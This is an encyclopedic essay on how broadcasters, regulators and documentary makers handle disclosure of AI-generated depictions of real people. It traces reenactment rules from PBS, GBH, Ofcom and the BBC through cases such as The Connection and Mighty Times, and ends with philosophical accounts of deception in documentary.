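# Disclosure Norms for AI-Generated Depictions of Real People in Documentary and Journalism

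## What counts as a synthetic depiction of a real person

Disclosure norms for AI-generated depictions of real people are the rules and customs by which documentary makers and journalists tell an audience that a face, voice or whole scene was generated by AI rather than recorded. A few are laws, more are in broadcasters' handbooks and trade guidelines, and some are only custom. The norms are new because the technology is. In 2019, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology needed two specialist companies, one for the voice and one for the picture, to make Richard Nixon appear to deliver a speech he never gave. By October 2025, OpenAI's video app Sora could generate clips of dead celebrities such as Fred Rogers, Tupac Shakur and Robin Williams so easily that many people in the entertainment industry were worried, according to Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*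 (2025).

Nonfiction media are works that their makers present as accounts of real people and events, including documentaries, news reports, current-affairs programs, factual podcasts and many YouTube videos. They use artifice such as music, narration and sometimes actors, but they differ from fiction in the understanding between maker and viewer. The Archival Producers Alliance, a group of researchers who find and verify old footage for documentaries, described this understanding in a late 2023 open letter, *New Documentary Filmmaker Group Calls for Industry to Establish AI Guidelines*, as an "implicit promise to the audience" that whatever a film presents as authentic material is authentic. Under that promise, viewers have grounds to complain if they mistake a generated clip for a recording, but not if they know they are watching actors.

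A synthetic depiction is an image, video or audio clip made or altered with AI so that an identifiable real person appears to do or say something no device recorded. An actor playing Nixon does not count, because no AI is involved, and neither does an AI-generated portrait of an invented person. A clip that carries a warning in every frame still counts, because the definition does not require deception.

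The EU's AI Act defines the legal term "deep fake" somewhat differently, as AI-made or AI-altered material that looks like real people, places, things or events and that someone would wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". A deep fake can therefore depict a building. It can also depict a person who doesn't exist but could, as the European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines of 20 July on the Act's transparency duties. The false appearance is essential, so an AI cartoon of a historical event does not qualify. The maker's intentions don't matter. The Commission lists untruthful representations of people or events in documentaries among the uses likely to mislead.

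### How the main kinds are made

To clone a voice, engineers train a model on recordings of a person's speech until it can reproduce the person's timbre and accent. The model can then produce new speech in two ways. In text-to-speech, someone types a sentence and the model converts it to speech in the cloned voice. In speech-to-speech, an actor performs the sentence and the model replaces the actor's vocal sound with the subject's, keeping the actor's timing and emotion. The Nixon film *In Event of Moon Disaster* used speech-to-speech, so any grief in the synthetic voice comes from the performance of the actor Lewis D. Wheeler. He re-recorded the team's samples of Nixon sentence by sentence so that the software could map one voice onto the other.

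A cloned voice can speak genuine words that the person wrote but never said aloud. For *Roadrunner*, a film about the late chef and broadcaster Anthony Bourdain, the director Morgan Neville had a clone speak a few sentences that Bourdain had written in a text exchange. Starling Lab, a research group that works on authenticating digital records, surveyed recent practice in *After the Rubicon* (2026). The survey attributes the backlash to Neville's silence about the clone, not to the words.

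Face replacement requires footage of a performer, whose face is replaced with another person's. Engineers train a neural network on many pictures of both people. In a common design, one part of the network reduces any face to a compact description of its pose, expression and lighting, and another part rebuilds a chosen face from that description. The network replaces the performer's face in each frame, so the subject seems to smile wherever the performer smiled. A related technique changes only the mouth. For the Nixon film, the company CannyAI took news footage of his resignation speech and changed the lips to match the new soundtrack. Filmmakers have also used face replacement to conceal people's identities, as David France did with refugees in *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020).

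To animate a photograph, a video model takes a real still as its starting frame and generates frames that could plausibly follow it, so that a head turns or a hand lifts. The photograph is evidence that these people once stood there, but their movement is a guess. Ava DuVernay's documentary *14th* (2026) includes a montage of animated photographs, mostly of historical Black social clubs and school photos. Monica Castillo, in The A.V. Club's *AI documentaries won’t let the dead rest* (2026), found the effect ghoulish. DuVernay says in The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI* (2026) that it has brought people "closer to that time in history". Castillo is nearly as critical of a documentary about the actor Vincent Price. By her description, that film is full of AI-generated footage of theaters and beaches around the archive pictures, but it does not alter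 Price himself and so contains no synthetic depiction of him.

A talking avatar is a digital figure of a person, built in computer graphics or generated from pictures, whose face and lips move to a soundtrack. Bahr (2026) reports in *Ashley St. Clair and Alex Gibney on AI* that Gibney's documentary about Elon Musk uses a computer-generated Musk to simulate an interview, with lines Musk said in other interviews. Gibney called the device deliberately ironic, a nod to Musk's idea that we all live in a simulation. The interview is a synthetic depiction because the conversation never took place, even though Musk's lines are authentic.

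A fully generated scene requires neither a performer nor original footage. The user gives a video model a written description and some reference pictures of the person. A typical model starts from random noise and removes it over many small steps to produce frames that match the description and keep the person's features consistent. The model uses patterns from its training footage to fill in whatever the description omits, such as the wallpaper, a person's posture, or how long they wait before answering. Documentary makers already use generated scenes for events that were never filmed. Starling Lab cites *Free Leonard Peltier*, by Jesse Short Bull and David France, and the Sky History series *Killer Kings*, whose producers turned to AI reenactments because traditional ones had become too expensive.

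These techniques vary widely in how much of a real recording they keep. Face replacement keeps a filmed performance, while an animated photograph keeps a single real moment. In a generated scene, the reference pictures determine the person's appearance but not the events shown.

### Restoration, color correction and ordinary editing

Most editing creates no synthetic depiction, even when AI does it. In explaining which AI output must carry machine-readable marks, the European Commission exempts noise reduction, stabilization, minor cropping, small color adjustments and even colorizing black-and-white footage. It does not exempt face replacement, realistic speech in a specific person's voice, or realistic video of events that did not occur. The test is whether a change affects the "meaning, style or intent" of the material. In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, Garina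 (2026) read the draft guidelines in much the same way, but warned that the boundary between a deepfake and ordinary editing still depends on case-by-case judgment.

That judgment is harder to make about enhanced footage. Editing software that sharpens old or blurry footage predicts the missing detail and recovers none of it, as shirin anlen and Kat Cizek point out in *AI Enhancement Isn’t Assistance—It’s Reconstruction, And That Changes Everything*, although the function is marketed as restoration. Their example is a security-camera frame of someone forty feet away. The face may occupy a few dozen pixels, but the enhanced version has eyelashes, skin texture and a firm jawline that the camera did not capture. The head of Topaz Labs, which makes one of the most widely used tools, told them the same thing about the software and advised caution with forensic material.

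In January 2026, an AI-enhanced still from blurry bystander video of a shooting in Minneapolis circulated widely and misled some viewers into thinking that the phone in Alex Pretti's hand was a gun.

The Commission's list is not much help in classifying the sharpening of a tiny face, which can be both "pixel filling" for "enhanced clarity", listed as a harmless edit, and "substantial facial modification", listed as a serious one. The rule of thumb from anlen and Cizek seems better. It says that invented detail rarely matters in foliage but often does in a face. If viewers will draw a conclusion about a person from detail that the model supplied, the result counts as a synthetic depiction, whatever the editing tool is called.

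Ordinary editing can still mislead. An editor without AI can splice half of one answer onto half of another and reverse what an interviewee meant. The profession has long had rules against this.

### Who sets the norms

The most immediate rules for a broadcast documentary are the broadcaster's own. Its standards department reviews programs and advises producers. PBS, the American public broadcaster, has told its producers in a guidance memo that its existing principles apply to generative AI, including the transparency principle that audiences should be able to judge for themselves how credible a work is. The Archival Producers Alliance's three directors describe this guidance in PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, which suggests that broadcasters and professional associations work closely together on these rules.

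In 2023 the archival producer Rachel Antell was working on a documentary when the filmmakers showed her AI images that they planned to place beside real archive photographs, according to Axios' *The fight to keep documentaries real*. Alarmed, she and two colleagues founded the Alliance and wrote guidelines, which advise filmmakers to tell audiences about generated material and to log every piece of it on a cue sheet, with the prompt and the software version. The Alliance can't fine anyone, so its directors hope that funders, festivals and broadcasters will include the guidelines in their own requirements. The Producers Guild (2025), presenting the guidelines, also mentions insurance and legal rights as practical reasons to keep such records.

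Legislatures and regulators can impose binding rules. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required "deployers", meaning those who use AI systems professionally, to disclose deep fakes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* lists the enforcers as national market surveillance authorities, the EU's AI Office for systems under its supervision, and the European Data Protection Supervisor where EU institutions are the users. In the United States, legislation comes mainly from the states. California, New York and Tennessee have been legislating on unauthorized uses of a person's voice and likeness, though such laws often exempt news and documentary work, as S. Horowitz's law firm note *When Artificial Intelligence Meets Documentary Truth* observes. Some countries also have a broadcasting regulator with its own code,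 such as Ofcom in Britain.

Platforms set the terms for what people upload, and a clip may reach far more viewers there than it did on television. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, expects labeling to fail as synthetic media improve. Starling Lab reports that he would rather fingerprint genuine footage when it is captured.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a documentary about Maria includes an important argument she had with her brother in 2009, which nobody filmed. The director proposes using an AI model to generate a 40-second scene of the argument, scripted from Maria's memory, and she agrees. The scene also shows her brother, with his real face.

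A producer would have to settle several things before broadcasting it.

- Is the scene accurate, and accurate to what? The only source is one participant's memory of something that happened 17 years ago, and her brother may remember it differently. Even a perfect memory of the words would leave the model to supply who stepped closer and whose face hardened first. Viewers could come away thinking that the brother was menacing without Maria or the director ever having decided that he was.
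- Whose consent does the production need? Maria can agree to the use of her own likeness. It is hard to see how she could agree to the use of his. There is also the matter of what she agreed to, since she said yes to an idea before there was any footage to look at.
- What should the label tell people, and for how long? The Alliance's suggestions include on-screen text, a watermark, narration, or a notice at the start of the program. "AI-generated" would tell viewers how the pictures came about. It would not tell them that one of the two people in the quarrel is the sole witness to it.
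- What happens when somebody reposts the clip? A notice at the start of the film is gone as soon as a viewer cuts out the 40 seconds. The Alliance warned in 2023 that generated material passed off as real in one film will travel into others and onto the internet, "forever muddying the historical record". The platform may owe viewers nothing under the AI Act: a service that only distributes other people's AI content, with no authority over how they used the AI, is not a deployer, as Reed Smith (2026) reads the Commission's final guidelines.

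The director could have hired two actors and staged the same quarrel from the same script. Castillo makes this point about *14th*, whose moving photographs show scenes that she thinks DuVernay could easily have staged. The Alliance's directors put generated material "on a continuum" with reenactment, but consider the risk greater because it takes so little time and money to produce. anlen and Cizek see a sharper difference. In a conventional reconstruction, they argue, somebody chose the details and could be asked to defend them, whereas the made-up parts of an AI reconstruction are "obscure and random". Attentive viewers can notice that an actor playing Maria has a different face, but the generated woman has Maria's face. It remains unclear whether her scene is a reenactment under another name or something that the people who wrote the old rules did not foresee.

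## The rules on reenactment before generative AI

Documentary makers were staging scenes long before television. In the 1920s, Robert Flaherty asked people to repeat their movements so that he could film them from several angles with a single camera. The television producer Ron Steinman considers this harmless in *Mockumentary Flap*. The observational filmmakers of the 1960s, among them Frederick Wiseman and the Maysles brothers, rejected anything scripted or rehearsed as a fabrication. In *Documentary Reenactments* (2014), the film scholar Bill Nichols writes that people once again take reenactment for granted, apart from occasional disputes over scenes that viewers could not tell from footage of the actual event. Broadcasters likewise permit staging, and their rules mostly concern how to keep viewers from mistaking it for a recording.

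### The PBS rule, condition by condition

The *Transparency* chapter of PBS's editorial standards covers "re-creations or simulations of actual events that did occur", where these are "necessary or desirable to inform the audience". Producers should make them "as accurate as possible" and identify them clearly whenever audience members "could reasonably be confused or misled". They can identify a re-creation in words, spoken or on screen, or through "overt stylization techniques" that make the staging readily apparent, such as different colors or camera speeds.

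The first condition is that the event happened. A producer cannot justify staging a meeting that never took place by captioning it "reenactment", because the caption would also be false. The condition is harder to apply when witnesses disagree about what happened, or when only the details are uncertain.

The phrase "as possible" ties the degree of accuracy required to whatever evidence survives, and PBS sets no minimum. A scene can meet the standard if it is built on a trial transcript, or on one person's recollection if that is all there is. In the invented example, Maria's memory of the quarrel with her brother would be enough.

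Whether producers must identify a scene as a reenactment depends on how viewers are likely to take it. A scene of the Crusades needs no caption because viewers know it can't be original footage. But they could mistake a street scene set in 1963 and shot on old film stock for real footage, since cameras were there at the time. Because of the word "reasonably", producers need not guard against every possible misunderstanding. But "a possibility" of confusion is a low threshold, so they should disclose in doubtful cases.

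PBS also seems to have tightened the clause on stylization. Its account of a 2021 film, discussed below, quotes a version that allowed "stylization techniques" without requiring them to be "overt" or to make the staging readily apparent. Under the older wording, a producer might have argued that a slight color shift was enough.

The current version ends by applying the same requirements to "any content generated by AI tools or services". On its face, this lets a producer generate a scene of a real event if it is accurate and viewers know what they are watching. But elsewhere in the standards, PBS requires producers to discuss any use of generative AI with its programming and standards staff, and warns that such tools may be unsuitable for news except in stories about the technology. Producers should also label technology-generated content when its origin is "material to understanding the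 content". This test is separate from the risk of confusion, because a viewer might recognize a scene as artificial and still need to know that software generated the gestures.

### The drawing in *The Blinding of Isaac Woodard*

PBS's *Lacking Visuals for Pivotal Historical Events, Film Takes Care with Re-creations* presents one of the broadcaster's own history films as a model. In 1946, police officers in South Carolina ordered Isaac Woodard, a decorated Black army sergeant still in uniform, off a bus and beat him with a club until he was permanently blind. The attack outraged President Truman and gave momentum to the civil rights movement, but nobody had photographed or filmed it.

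The producers of the series *American Experience* chose an impressionistic animation. They based the order of events on Woodard's affidavit and on court testimony. In an early mock-up, a drawing of Woodard filled the frame, and the team realized that viewers could mistake it for a photograph. They changed the animation to show him from the side and from behind. "We didn't want there to be any ambiguity," said the executive producer, Cameo George.

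The scene was animated, which most people would call overt stylization, but one frame still came too close to a photograph. A scene therefore has to be stylized throughout. The team removed the most recognizable view of Woodard's face, although a caption might have satisfied the letter of the rule.

They took similar care over the trial of the police chief, whom an all-white jury acquitted. They used a Southern courtroom of the right period and built the crowd from photographs taken at the time. The people in those photographs had not necessarily attended the trial or sided with the defendant, so the team put filters over their faces to keep any individual from appearing to support, in George's words, "a clearly racist and abusive white sheriff". The reenactment clause contains nothing about bystanders. The team was trying to be fair to people whom the film had no reason to accuse, and the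 same judgment would protect Maria's brother.

### Frontline, Ofcom and the BBC

GBH, the Boston station that produces the investigative series *Frontline*, has more detailed rules. Its *Journalistic Guidelines* (2011) require reenactments in public affairs programs to be "clearly and unmistakably labeled" or otherwise clearly signaled if there is "a significant chance" that viewers will be confused. That threshold is higher than PBS's, though GBH adds that public affairs programs especially need great care. Makers of historical programs have more freedom. They must discuss with the executive producer how much information the drama may convey, whether the characters may speak, and where any dialogue comes from. If they invent dialogue, they must consult academic experts.

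GBH has stricter rules for computer-generated imagery than for actors. If a viewer could reasonably believe that such images are real, "the technique should be avoided", and labeling them does not make them acceptable, as it would for a scene staged with actors. GBH makes an exception for certain history and science programs that re-create places or scenes nobody can film today. The executive producer must approve the material, and the script must give a source for every factual assertion in it. Oddly, GBH recommends disclosure in these cases but does not require it. Realistic AI-generated footage is computer-generated imagery on any plain reading, so under these guidelines a *Frontline* producer would start with a presumption against using it, whereas the PBS rule allows it by default.

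A related rule covers still photographs. In news and public affairs, producers may crop a photograph or move the camera across it, but they may not add, remove or rearrange elements without telling the viewer. In other programs they have some latitude to alter photographs, as long as the result never presents something "not supported by the facts". Animating a photograph seems closer to altering it than to moving a camera across it, because animation adds a gesture that nobody photographed.

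In Britain, rule 2.2 of the code in Ofcom's *Section two* (2021) requires that factual programs "must not materially mislead the audience". The section has no general clause on reenactment and does not require a label. It has specific requirements only for simulated news, which broadcasters must present so that there is "no reasonable possibility" of anyone mistaking it for actual news.

The word "materially" narrows the rule. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section 2* (2017) explains that the rule is aimed at misleading material that causes or could cause harm or offence. Ofcom will not take up a complaint about inaccuracy alone in a non-news program. A reenactment with the wrong furniture would therefore be allowed, and so, probably, would an unlabeled but accurate scene that did no harm. The unlabeled scene would break the PBS rule.

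Ofcom can still find harm in a program when no staged footage is at issue. In February 2025 the BBC broadcast *Gaza: How to Survive a Warzone*, a documentary narrated by a 13-year-old boy, without telling viewers that his father was a deputy minister of agriculture in the Hamas-run administration. Ofcom (2025) found the omission materially misleading because the fact might have been highly relevant to how viewers judged the narrator and what he told them. Julian Wilkins (2025), in a legal note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, explains that Ofcom asked first whether the omission made the content misleading, and then whether it caused or could cause harm to audiences. On the second question, Ofcom reasoned that people place a great deal of trust in a BBC program about that war, and that the failure could erode it. Ofcom's *Decision* (2025) records that, as a penalty, the BBC had to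 broadcast a statement of the findings on BBC2 on 17 November, at the hour when the film had first been shown.

If lost trust counts as harm, rule 2.2 applies more widely than the 2017 guidance suggests. It also covers facts about the source of a scene, which PBS and GBH mostly address outside their reenactment rules. A British broadcaster that correctly labeled Maria's quarrel as AI-generated, but didn't say that the script followed her account and that her brother disputed it, might still break the rule.

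The BBC has its own guidelines on top of the code. The 2025 edition, in force since 1 September, added a passage on AI to the chapter on accuracy, the trade magazine Broadcast reported. The BBC "must not knowingly and materially mislead audiences through any use of AI". Its use of AI must be clear to the audience in a way that suits the context, and the guidelines say it may help to explain how and why a production used AI. Independent producers must raise their plans for AI during commissioning.

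The word "knowingly" makes the BBC's prohibition narrower than Ofcom's. In the Gaza case, the production company HOYO Films knew who the boy's father was and had not told the BBC. Ofcom still held the BBC responsible, because broadcasters are accountable for what they air and the BBC's checks had been poor. A broadcaster that airs a generated scene without knowing how its supplier made it should expect Ofcom to treat it similarly.

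Channel 4's *Viewer trust* has the bluntest British wording. If a program claims or suggests that footage is "actuality", meaning a record of events as they happened, the footage must be that, or viewers must be told it isn't. Nonfiction programs may never present "something that did not" happen as if it did.

### Cases that tested the rule

Errol Morris's *The Thin Blue Line* (1988) is the usual example of staging that deceives nobody. The film is about the murder of a Dallas police officer, and Nichols notes that accounts of the murder differ radically. Morris staged the shooting repeatedly, changing it to match what different people claimed. The lighting resembles a crime thriller's, and at one point a milkshake flies through the air in slow motion. The versions contradict one another, and no viewer could mistake them for footage of the actual shooting.

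The film still fits the PBS rule awkwardly, because the murder occurred but most of the versions on screen did not, and some are deliberately inaccurate. Morris's reenactments show what witnesses said happened. The repetition makes this clear, whereas a single polished version would have hidden it.

On 21 July 1989, ABC's *World News Tonight* covered Felix Bloch, an American diplomat under investigation for espionage. It aired two grainy photographs that ABC said showed Bloch handing a briefcase to a Soviet agent in a European capital. The men were stand-ins, but the photographs were not labeled as a reenactment. ABC conceded that the missing label was a "terrible mistake", but *Journalism and Fakery Don't Mix* (1989), a Los Angeles Times editorial, complained that the network continued to defend dramatizing the news.

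ABC News's president, Roone Arledge, blamed a production error. According to his account in the Los Angeles Times' *First Off* (1989), the producers had wanted an artist's sketch of the handover, but no artist was available, so a producer took a Polaroid of people posing the scene, intending to turn it into a sketch electronically. The untreated photograph went on air without the control room's knowledge. If Arledge was right, the image caused a national scandal only because it had not been made to look like a sketch.

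The more serious problem was that, on the basis of an allegation, ABC showed an identifiable man committing a crime. Bloch was a suspect, and nobody had established that the handover in the picture took place. Neither a label nor a sketch would have solved this. The Los Angeles Times thought staged pictures of alleged crimes were particularly dangerous, and predicted that viewers would remember the scene long after forgetting the disclaimer.

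In November 1989, NBC stopped using re-creations in news and moved *Yesterday, Today & Tomorrow*, the one NBC News program that relied on them, to its entertainment division. The decision apparently followed research showing that the technique confused viewers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NBC to Drop News Show Re-Creations* (1989). It is hard to say how much the research influenced the decision, because it also covered other companies' programs and an executive admitted that criticism from respected colleagues had played a part. Michael Gartner, who ran NBC News, maintained that the scenes had been responsible and accurate. CBS was also backing away from reenactments. Staff on Connie Chung's program had orders not to shoot three they had planned, CBS sources said in the Los Angeles Times' *'Connie Chung' May Scrap Re-Enactments* (1989).

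Britain already had a labeling rule when Carlton broke it with *The Connection*, a documentary that its subsidiary Central broadcast on ITV in October 1996. The film purported to reveal a new route for smuggling heroin from Colombia to Britain. The Independent Television Commission (ITC), which regulated commercial television before Ofcom, listed the fabrications in a press release of 18 December 1998. According to the ITC (1998), the "cartel leader" was a retired bank cashier with low-level drug connections, the secret location of his interview was the producer's hotel room, and the heroin was sweets. Viewers saw a courier apparently board a flight for London, but he never left Colombia, and the crew filmed the second half of the journey six months later.

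The ITC fined Central £2 million, and it had also seriously considered shortening the company's license. The only earlier fine on a terrestrial broadcaster had been £500,000. The commission found breaches on ten of eleven points, under two sections of its code, one on respect for the truth and one requiring on-screen labels for reconstructions in factual programs.

The ITC rejected one allegation, accepting that a police raid was not a reconstruction. A label could not have fixed many of the other problems. Calling the courier's journey a "reconstruction" would have told viewers that it was based on a real journey, when there was no evidence that the route existed. Other breaches were smaller. Soon afterwards, the ITC fined Channel 4 £150,000 under the same labeling section for *Too Much Too Young: Chickens*, a partly faked documentary about young male prostitutes in Glasgow, as The Media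 Leader's *ITC Fines Channel 4 For Fake Chickens* reported.

*Mighty Times: The Children's March* is a harder case because its story was true. The film, which won the Academy Award for documentary short in February 2005, tells of the children who marched against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963. The directing and producing team, Bobby Houston and Robert Hudson, mixed archive footage with scenes they filmed themselves. Steinman reports that they used antique cameras, distressed film stock, period vehicles and a cast of about 700, and that people who rewatched the film more carefully judged at least half of it to be staged.

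Steve Kalafer, the producer of a losing nominee, complained to the Academy that the film did not disclose which parts were reenactments. Hudson called him a sore loser, The Advocate's *Oscar nominees swap accusations* (2005) reported, but pointed out no error in the complaint. The team called its technique "faux doc". Another version of the film had a disclaimer and a border of film sprocket holes around the staged shots, but the version that Academy members saw had neither. Houston and Hudson said that HBO had asked them to leave the markers out, which HBO denied.

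After the complaint, the Academy asked Jon Else, who had been series producer of the civil rights history *Eyes on the Prize*, to review the film. Else also found that some of the genuine archive footage had been shot elsewhere, including at the Watts riot in Los Angeles. He did not dispute the film's account of what happened in Birmingham, but he objected to "the evidence that's put on the screen". Viewers who believed the film's account would have learned nothing false about the march, but they would have been wrong to think they had seen it.

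The film kept its Oscar because the Academy's rules allowed "partial reenactment" as long as the emphasis was on fact. The rules did not limit the amount of reenactment or require a label. The International Documentary Association reported that the Academy then promised to examine them.

### What filmmakers thought they owed

The Academy case showed that few rules governed documentaries outside a broadcaster's standards department. In *Honest Truths* (2009), Patricia Aufderheide, Peter Jaszi and Mridu Chandra of American University set out to learn what filmmakers did without a code. They conducted 45 long interviews with American directors and producer-directors, asking them to describe ethical problems that had recently come up in their work.

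Despite the lack of written standards, the filmmakers agreed that they had a duty to do no harm to their subjects, protect vulnerable ones, and honor viewers' trust. Aufderheide later wrote for the International Documentary Association that filmmakers widely share such principles but seldom put them into words.

The principle about viewers was looser than the PBS rule. Aufderheide, in comments relayed by POV Magazine's *Cautionary Tales*, said filmmakers typically saw an ethical question in rearranged chronology only if it "fundamentally alters the interpretation of what happened". A director with that view asks whether viewers end up with the right understanding of events. The complaint about *Mighty Times* was that viewers were wrong about the footage, and Houston and Hudson could have given them the right understanding of events while still leaving them wrong about the footage.

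These interviews record what filmmakers believe about their own conduct, and the study covered only 45 of them in one country. The filmmakers did also admit to lapses. Many were frustrated by working conditions that pushed them to violate their own moral code, according to the Center for Media & Social Impact's *Documentary standards and practices are missing*. Filmmakers' organizations still resisted writing codes of ethics, partly because media lawyers disliked such documents. Many filmmakers also found the PBS standards too onerous, mainly in their funding requirements. The Archival Producers Alliance therefore issued its guidelines on AI to a field that was not used to shared written rules.

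### Where the rule was already loose

None of the main reenactment clauses specifies where a disclosure must appear. PBS accepts "verbal or text disclosures", so a line in the closing credits could satisfy PBS, but it would come too late to prevent confusion during the scene, and many people will have stopped watching. GBH encourages disclosures that viewers can easily absorb, which counts against a credit in small type, but leaves the position to the producer. In 2017 guidance on warnings about dubious health and financial claims, Ofcom observed that one message at the beginning or end of a long program may be insufficient, and that a message scrolling across the screen throughout may lose its impact through over-exposure. By that reasoning, the best place for a notice is at the staged scene, although directors are most reluctant to interrupt the viewer there.

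The rules are also weak on composite scenes, which join genuine pieces of several events into a single event that never happened. Wildlife filmmakers routinely do this. In PBS's *Editorial Standards Apply When Filming Animals in Nature, Too*, Fred Kaufman, executive producer of the series *Nature*, describes a killer whale attack on a seal that took two months to shoot. The crew had a single camera and combined shots from different attacks. Kaufman considers this acceptable if the scene accurately shows how the animals behave and the program does not present them as the same individuals throughout.

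He drew the line at *Snow Bears*, in which several polar bear families play one family on its journey to the sea. The opening narration told viewers that they were watching a dramatization, and a notice at the end explained that the footage showed more than one family. Composite footage of whales can support a claim about the species without misrepresenting any particular whale's life, but *Snow Bears* told the story of a particular family. Almost every scene with people is about an individual, so a composite argument or a composite arrest needs at least the disclosures that *Snow Bears* carried.

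Shifting the order of real scenes creates a milder version of the same problem. Davis Guggenheim filmed a mother for one of his documentaries and used the footage out of chronological order. By the standard Aufderheide attributes to filmmakers, that matters only if it changes the meaning. Responding to a journalist, Gordon Quinn, a veteran director at the Chicago company Kartemquin, was struck that Guggenheim had not pursued a more honest emotional context, according to POV Magazine. Because the mother was real and appeared as herself, viewers would have no reason to suspect the order of events.

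The word "re-creation" clearly covers subjects who act out their own past, but the rules have no separate provision for them. In Werner Herzog's *Little Dieter Needs to Fly*, Dieter Dengler, an American pilot who escaped from captivity in Laos, goes back there and plays his younger self while local villagers play his captors. In *Chile, Obstinate Memory*, four of President Salvador Allende's former bodyguards walk beside a moving car with their hands on its body, as they had done before the coup of 1973. The director, Patricio Guzmán, cuts between this and footage of the actual motorcade. Nichols contrasts the large black limousine and the crowds along the route in the old footage with the small red sedan on an empty country road in the re-creation.

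Scenes in which guards reenact their own actions decades later hardly need a caption, because viewers can see from the men's age that this is not the original event. The performance also has some value as evidence, since the guards retain a physical memory of how they walked and where they looked. But they are still performing, and their memories may be selective and self-serving.

A reenactment can be unreliable even when the real people play themselves. Nichols also discusses a film that Romania's communist government made about a bank robbery, in which the captured robbers had to act out the planning, the crime, their confessions and the trial. In a scene the government wrote, one robber denies everything until a prosecutor produces the weapons, then confesses in a flat voice with his eyes lowered. All the robbers were executed except one, the grandmother of the filmmaker who later found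 the footage.

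## When a synthetic scene deceives its audience

Broadcasters wrote their reenactment rules to keep audiences from being misled, but they largely left "misled" undefined. Philosophers have been more precise, and James Edwin Mahon collects their definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). On the traditional view, to deceive people is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. A clip that fools nobody therefore hasn't deceived anyone, even if its maker meant it to. "Mislead" is broader and includes causing false beliefs by accident.

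To fit generated footage, the traditional definition of deception has to cover silence, because a director who leaves out a caption has stated nothing. Mahon accepts that people can deceive by keeping quiet. The definition should arguably also cover filmmakers who don't know whether what they show is true. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, Michael knows nothing about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it turns out to be dangerous. Under the traditional definition, Michael hasn't deceived her, because he never believed that the bridge was dangerous. Thomas Carson's version counts this as deception because it requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim. Mahon isn't convinced that this change is necessary, but generated scenes are a good reason to make it, since they are full of gestures whose accuracy nobody on the production has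 any belief about. With both changes, filmmakers deceive an audience when, through what they show or leave out, they intentionally cause viewers to hold or keep a false belief that the filmmakers don't hold themselves.

Lying is narrower than deception because it requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Someone who wears a police uniform without being an officer deceives people but doesn't lie. An unlabeled generated clip is like the uniform, but captioning it "home video, 2009" would be a lie. People can also deceive using only true statements. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino that week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but doesn't mention that she went on a date with him the night before. A filmmaker who tells critics that every word in a scene is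 authentic may also be using a true statement to deceive.

A director who trusts a wrongly dated photograph misleads viewers without deceiving them. The mistake doesn't make the film partly fictional, because errors in nonfiction are false utterances about the real world, as Sellors (2014) argues in *What in the World Distinguishes Fiction from Nonfiction Film?* The PBS rule still covers this director because it depends on whether viewers could be confused, not on what the director intended.

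### What a documentary asserts

Fiction films constantly show things that are false, but they rarely deceive anyone. The philosopher Noël Carroll explained why in a 1997 essay, reprinted in Carroll and Choi's *Philosophy of Film*. Fiction filmmakers intend the audience to suppose the content, as people do for the sake of argument. Documentary makers intend the audience to believe the content, and to believe it because the audience recognizes that intention. Carroll calls documentaries films of "presumptive assertion". He uses "presumptive" because the maker may be lying, but a maker who presents a film this way is committed to its truth and to the standards of evidence that suit its subject.

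Viewers learn what kind of film they are watching mostly from advertisements, listings, reviews and title cards, a form of labeling Carroll calls indexing. The pictures aren't a reliable guide because, as Carroll (1983) points out in *From Real to Reel*, a fiction filmmaker can imitate any documentary technique, as the makers of *The Battle of Algiers* and *David Holzman's Diary* did. So when a film is sold as a documentary, viewers will take a generated clip in it as documentary footage unless something marks the clip as generated.

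Carroll rejects the idea that a documentary is a film whose viewers take each image for a "trace", a photographic record of the thing it appears to show. His example is *Nautilus*, a History Channel film about submarines. As the narrator describes the sinking of HMS *Cressy* in the First World War, a sailor's cap drifts to the seabed in modern color. The audience is supposed to believe that a submarine torpedoed the *Cressy*, killing men aboard, but nobody takes the shot for wartime footage. On this account, a film could consist entirely of computer-generated imagery and still be a documentary.

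Carl Plantinga objected that this suits narrated films better than observational ones. D. A. Pennebaker's *Dont Look Back*, for example, follows Bob Dylan on tour in 1965 and makes few explicit claims about him. According to Terrone's *Documentaries, Docudramas, and Perceptual Beliefs* (2020), Plantinga's answer is that the maker of such a film implicitly asserts that viewers can rely on its pictures and sounds to learn what the subject looked and sounded like. In a passage quoted in Baumann's *Forms of Truth Telling* (2025), Plantinga says people expect a documentary to offer "a reliable record, account of, argument about, or analysis of" some part of the world. Since a record is only one item on that list, a documentary maker can make claims about events, the footage, or both, and audiences don't always know which they are getting.

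### Two false beliefs

A synthetic scene can make viewers falsely believe that the event happened as shown, or that a camera or microphone captured the scene. Viewers can hold either false belief without the other.

Viewers of *Mighty Times* came away broadly right about the Birmingham march but wrong about the footage. The article *Identifying Documentary; Against the Trace Account* imagines a simpler case, in which a filmmaker uses footage of Hitler speaking in Munich in 1935 to represent a speech he gave in Berlin in 1934. Viewers could learn the truth about the Berlin speech while being wrong about where the footage came from. Terrone imagines a filmmaker who drops a sailor's cap into a water tank to represent the sinking of the battleship *Bismarck*. If viewers recognize the tank, they correctly believe they are watching a reenactment and use it to think about the ship. If the filmmaker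 passes the shot off as footage from the sinking, it deceives them.

Michael Moore's *Roger & Me* (1989) has the opposite fault. Its editing suggests a distorted timeline of what happened before and after a General Motors plant closed in Flint, Michigan. Viewers could correctly take its documentary footage for recordings and still get the history wrong. Moore has said he never asserted that the events occurred in that order. Friend replies in *Falsehoods in film* that critics can fault the chronology whether or not he asserted it.

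A third case shows why labels have limits. In his 1983 article, Carroll imagines a documentary called *The Pearl Harbor Tragedy*, whose director adds a fictional patrol boat with a broken radio, racing to Hawaii to warn of the Japanese attack. If the director put the word "reenactment" in the corner of the screen, viewers would no longer think a camera had been on the boat, but they would still believe the boat had existed.

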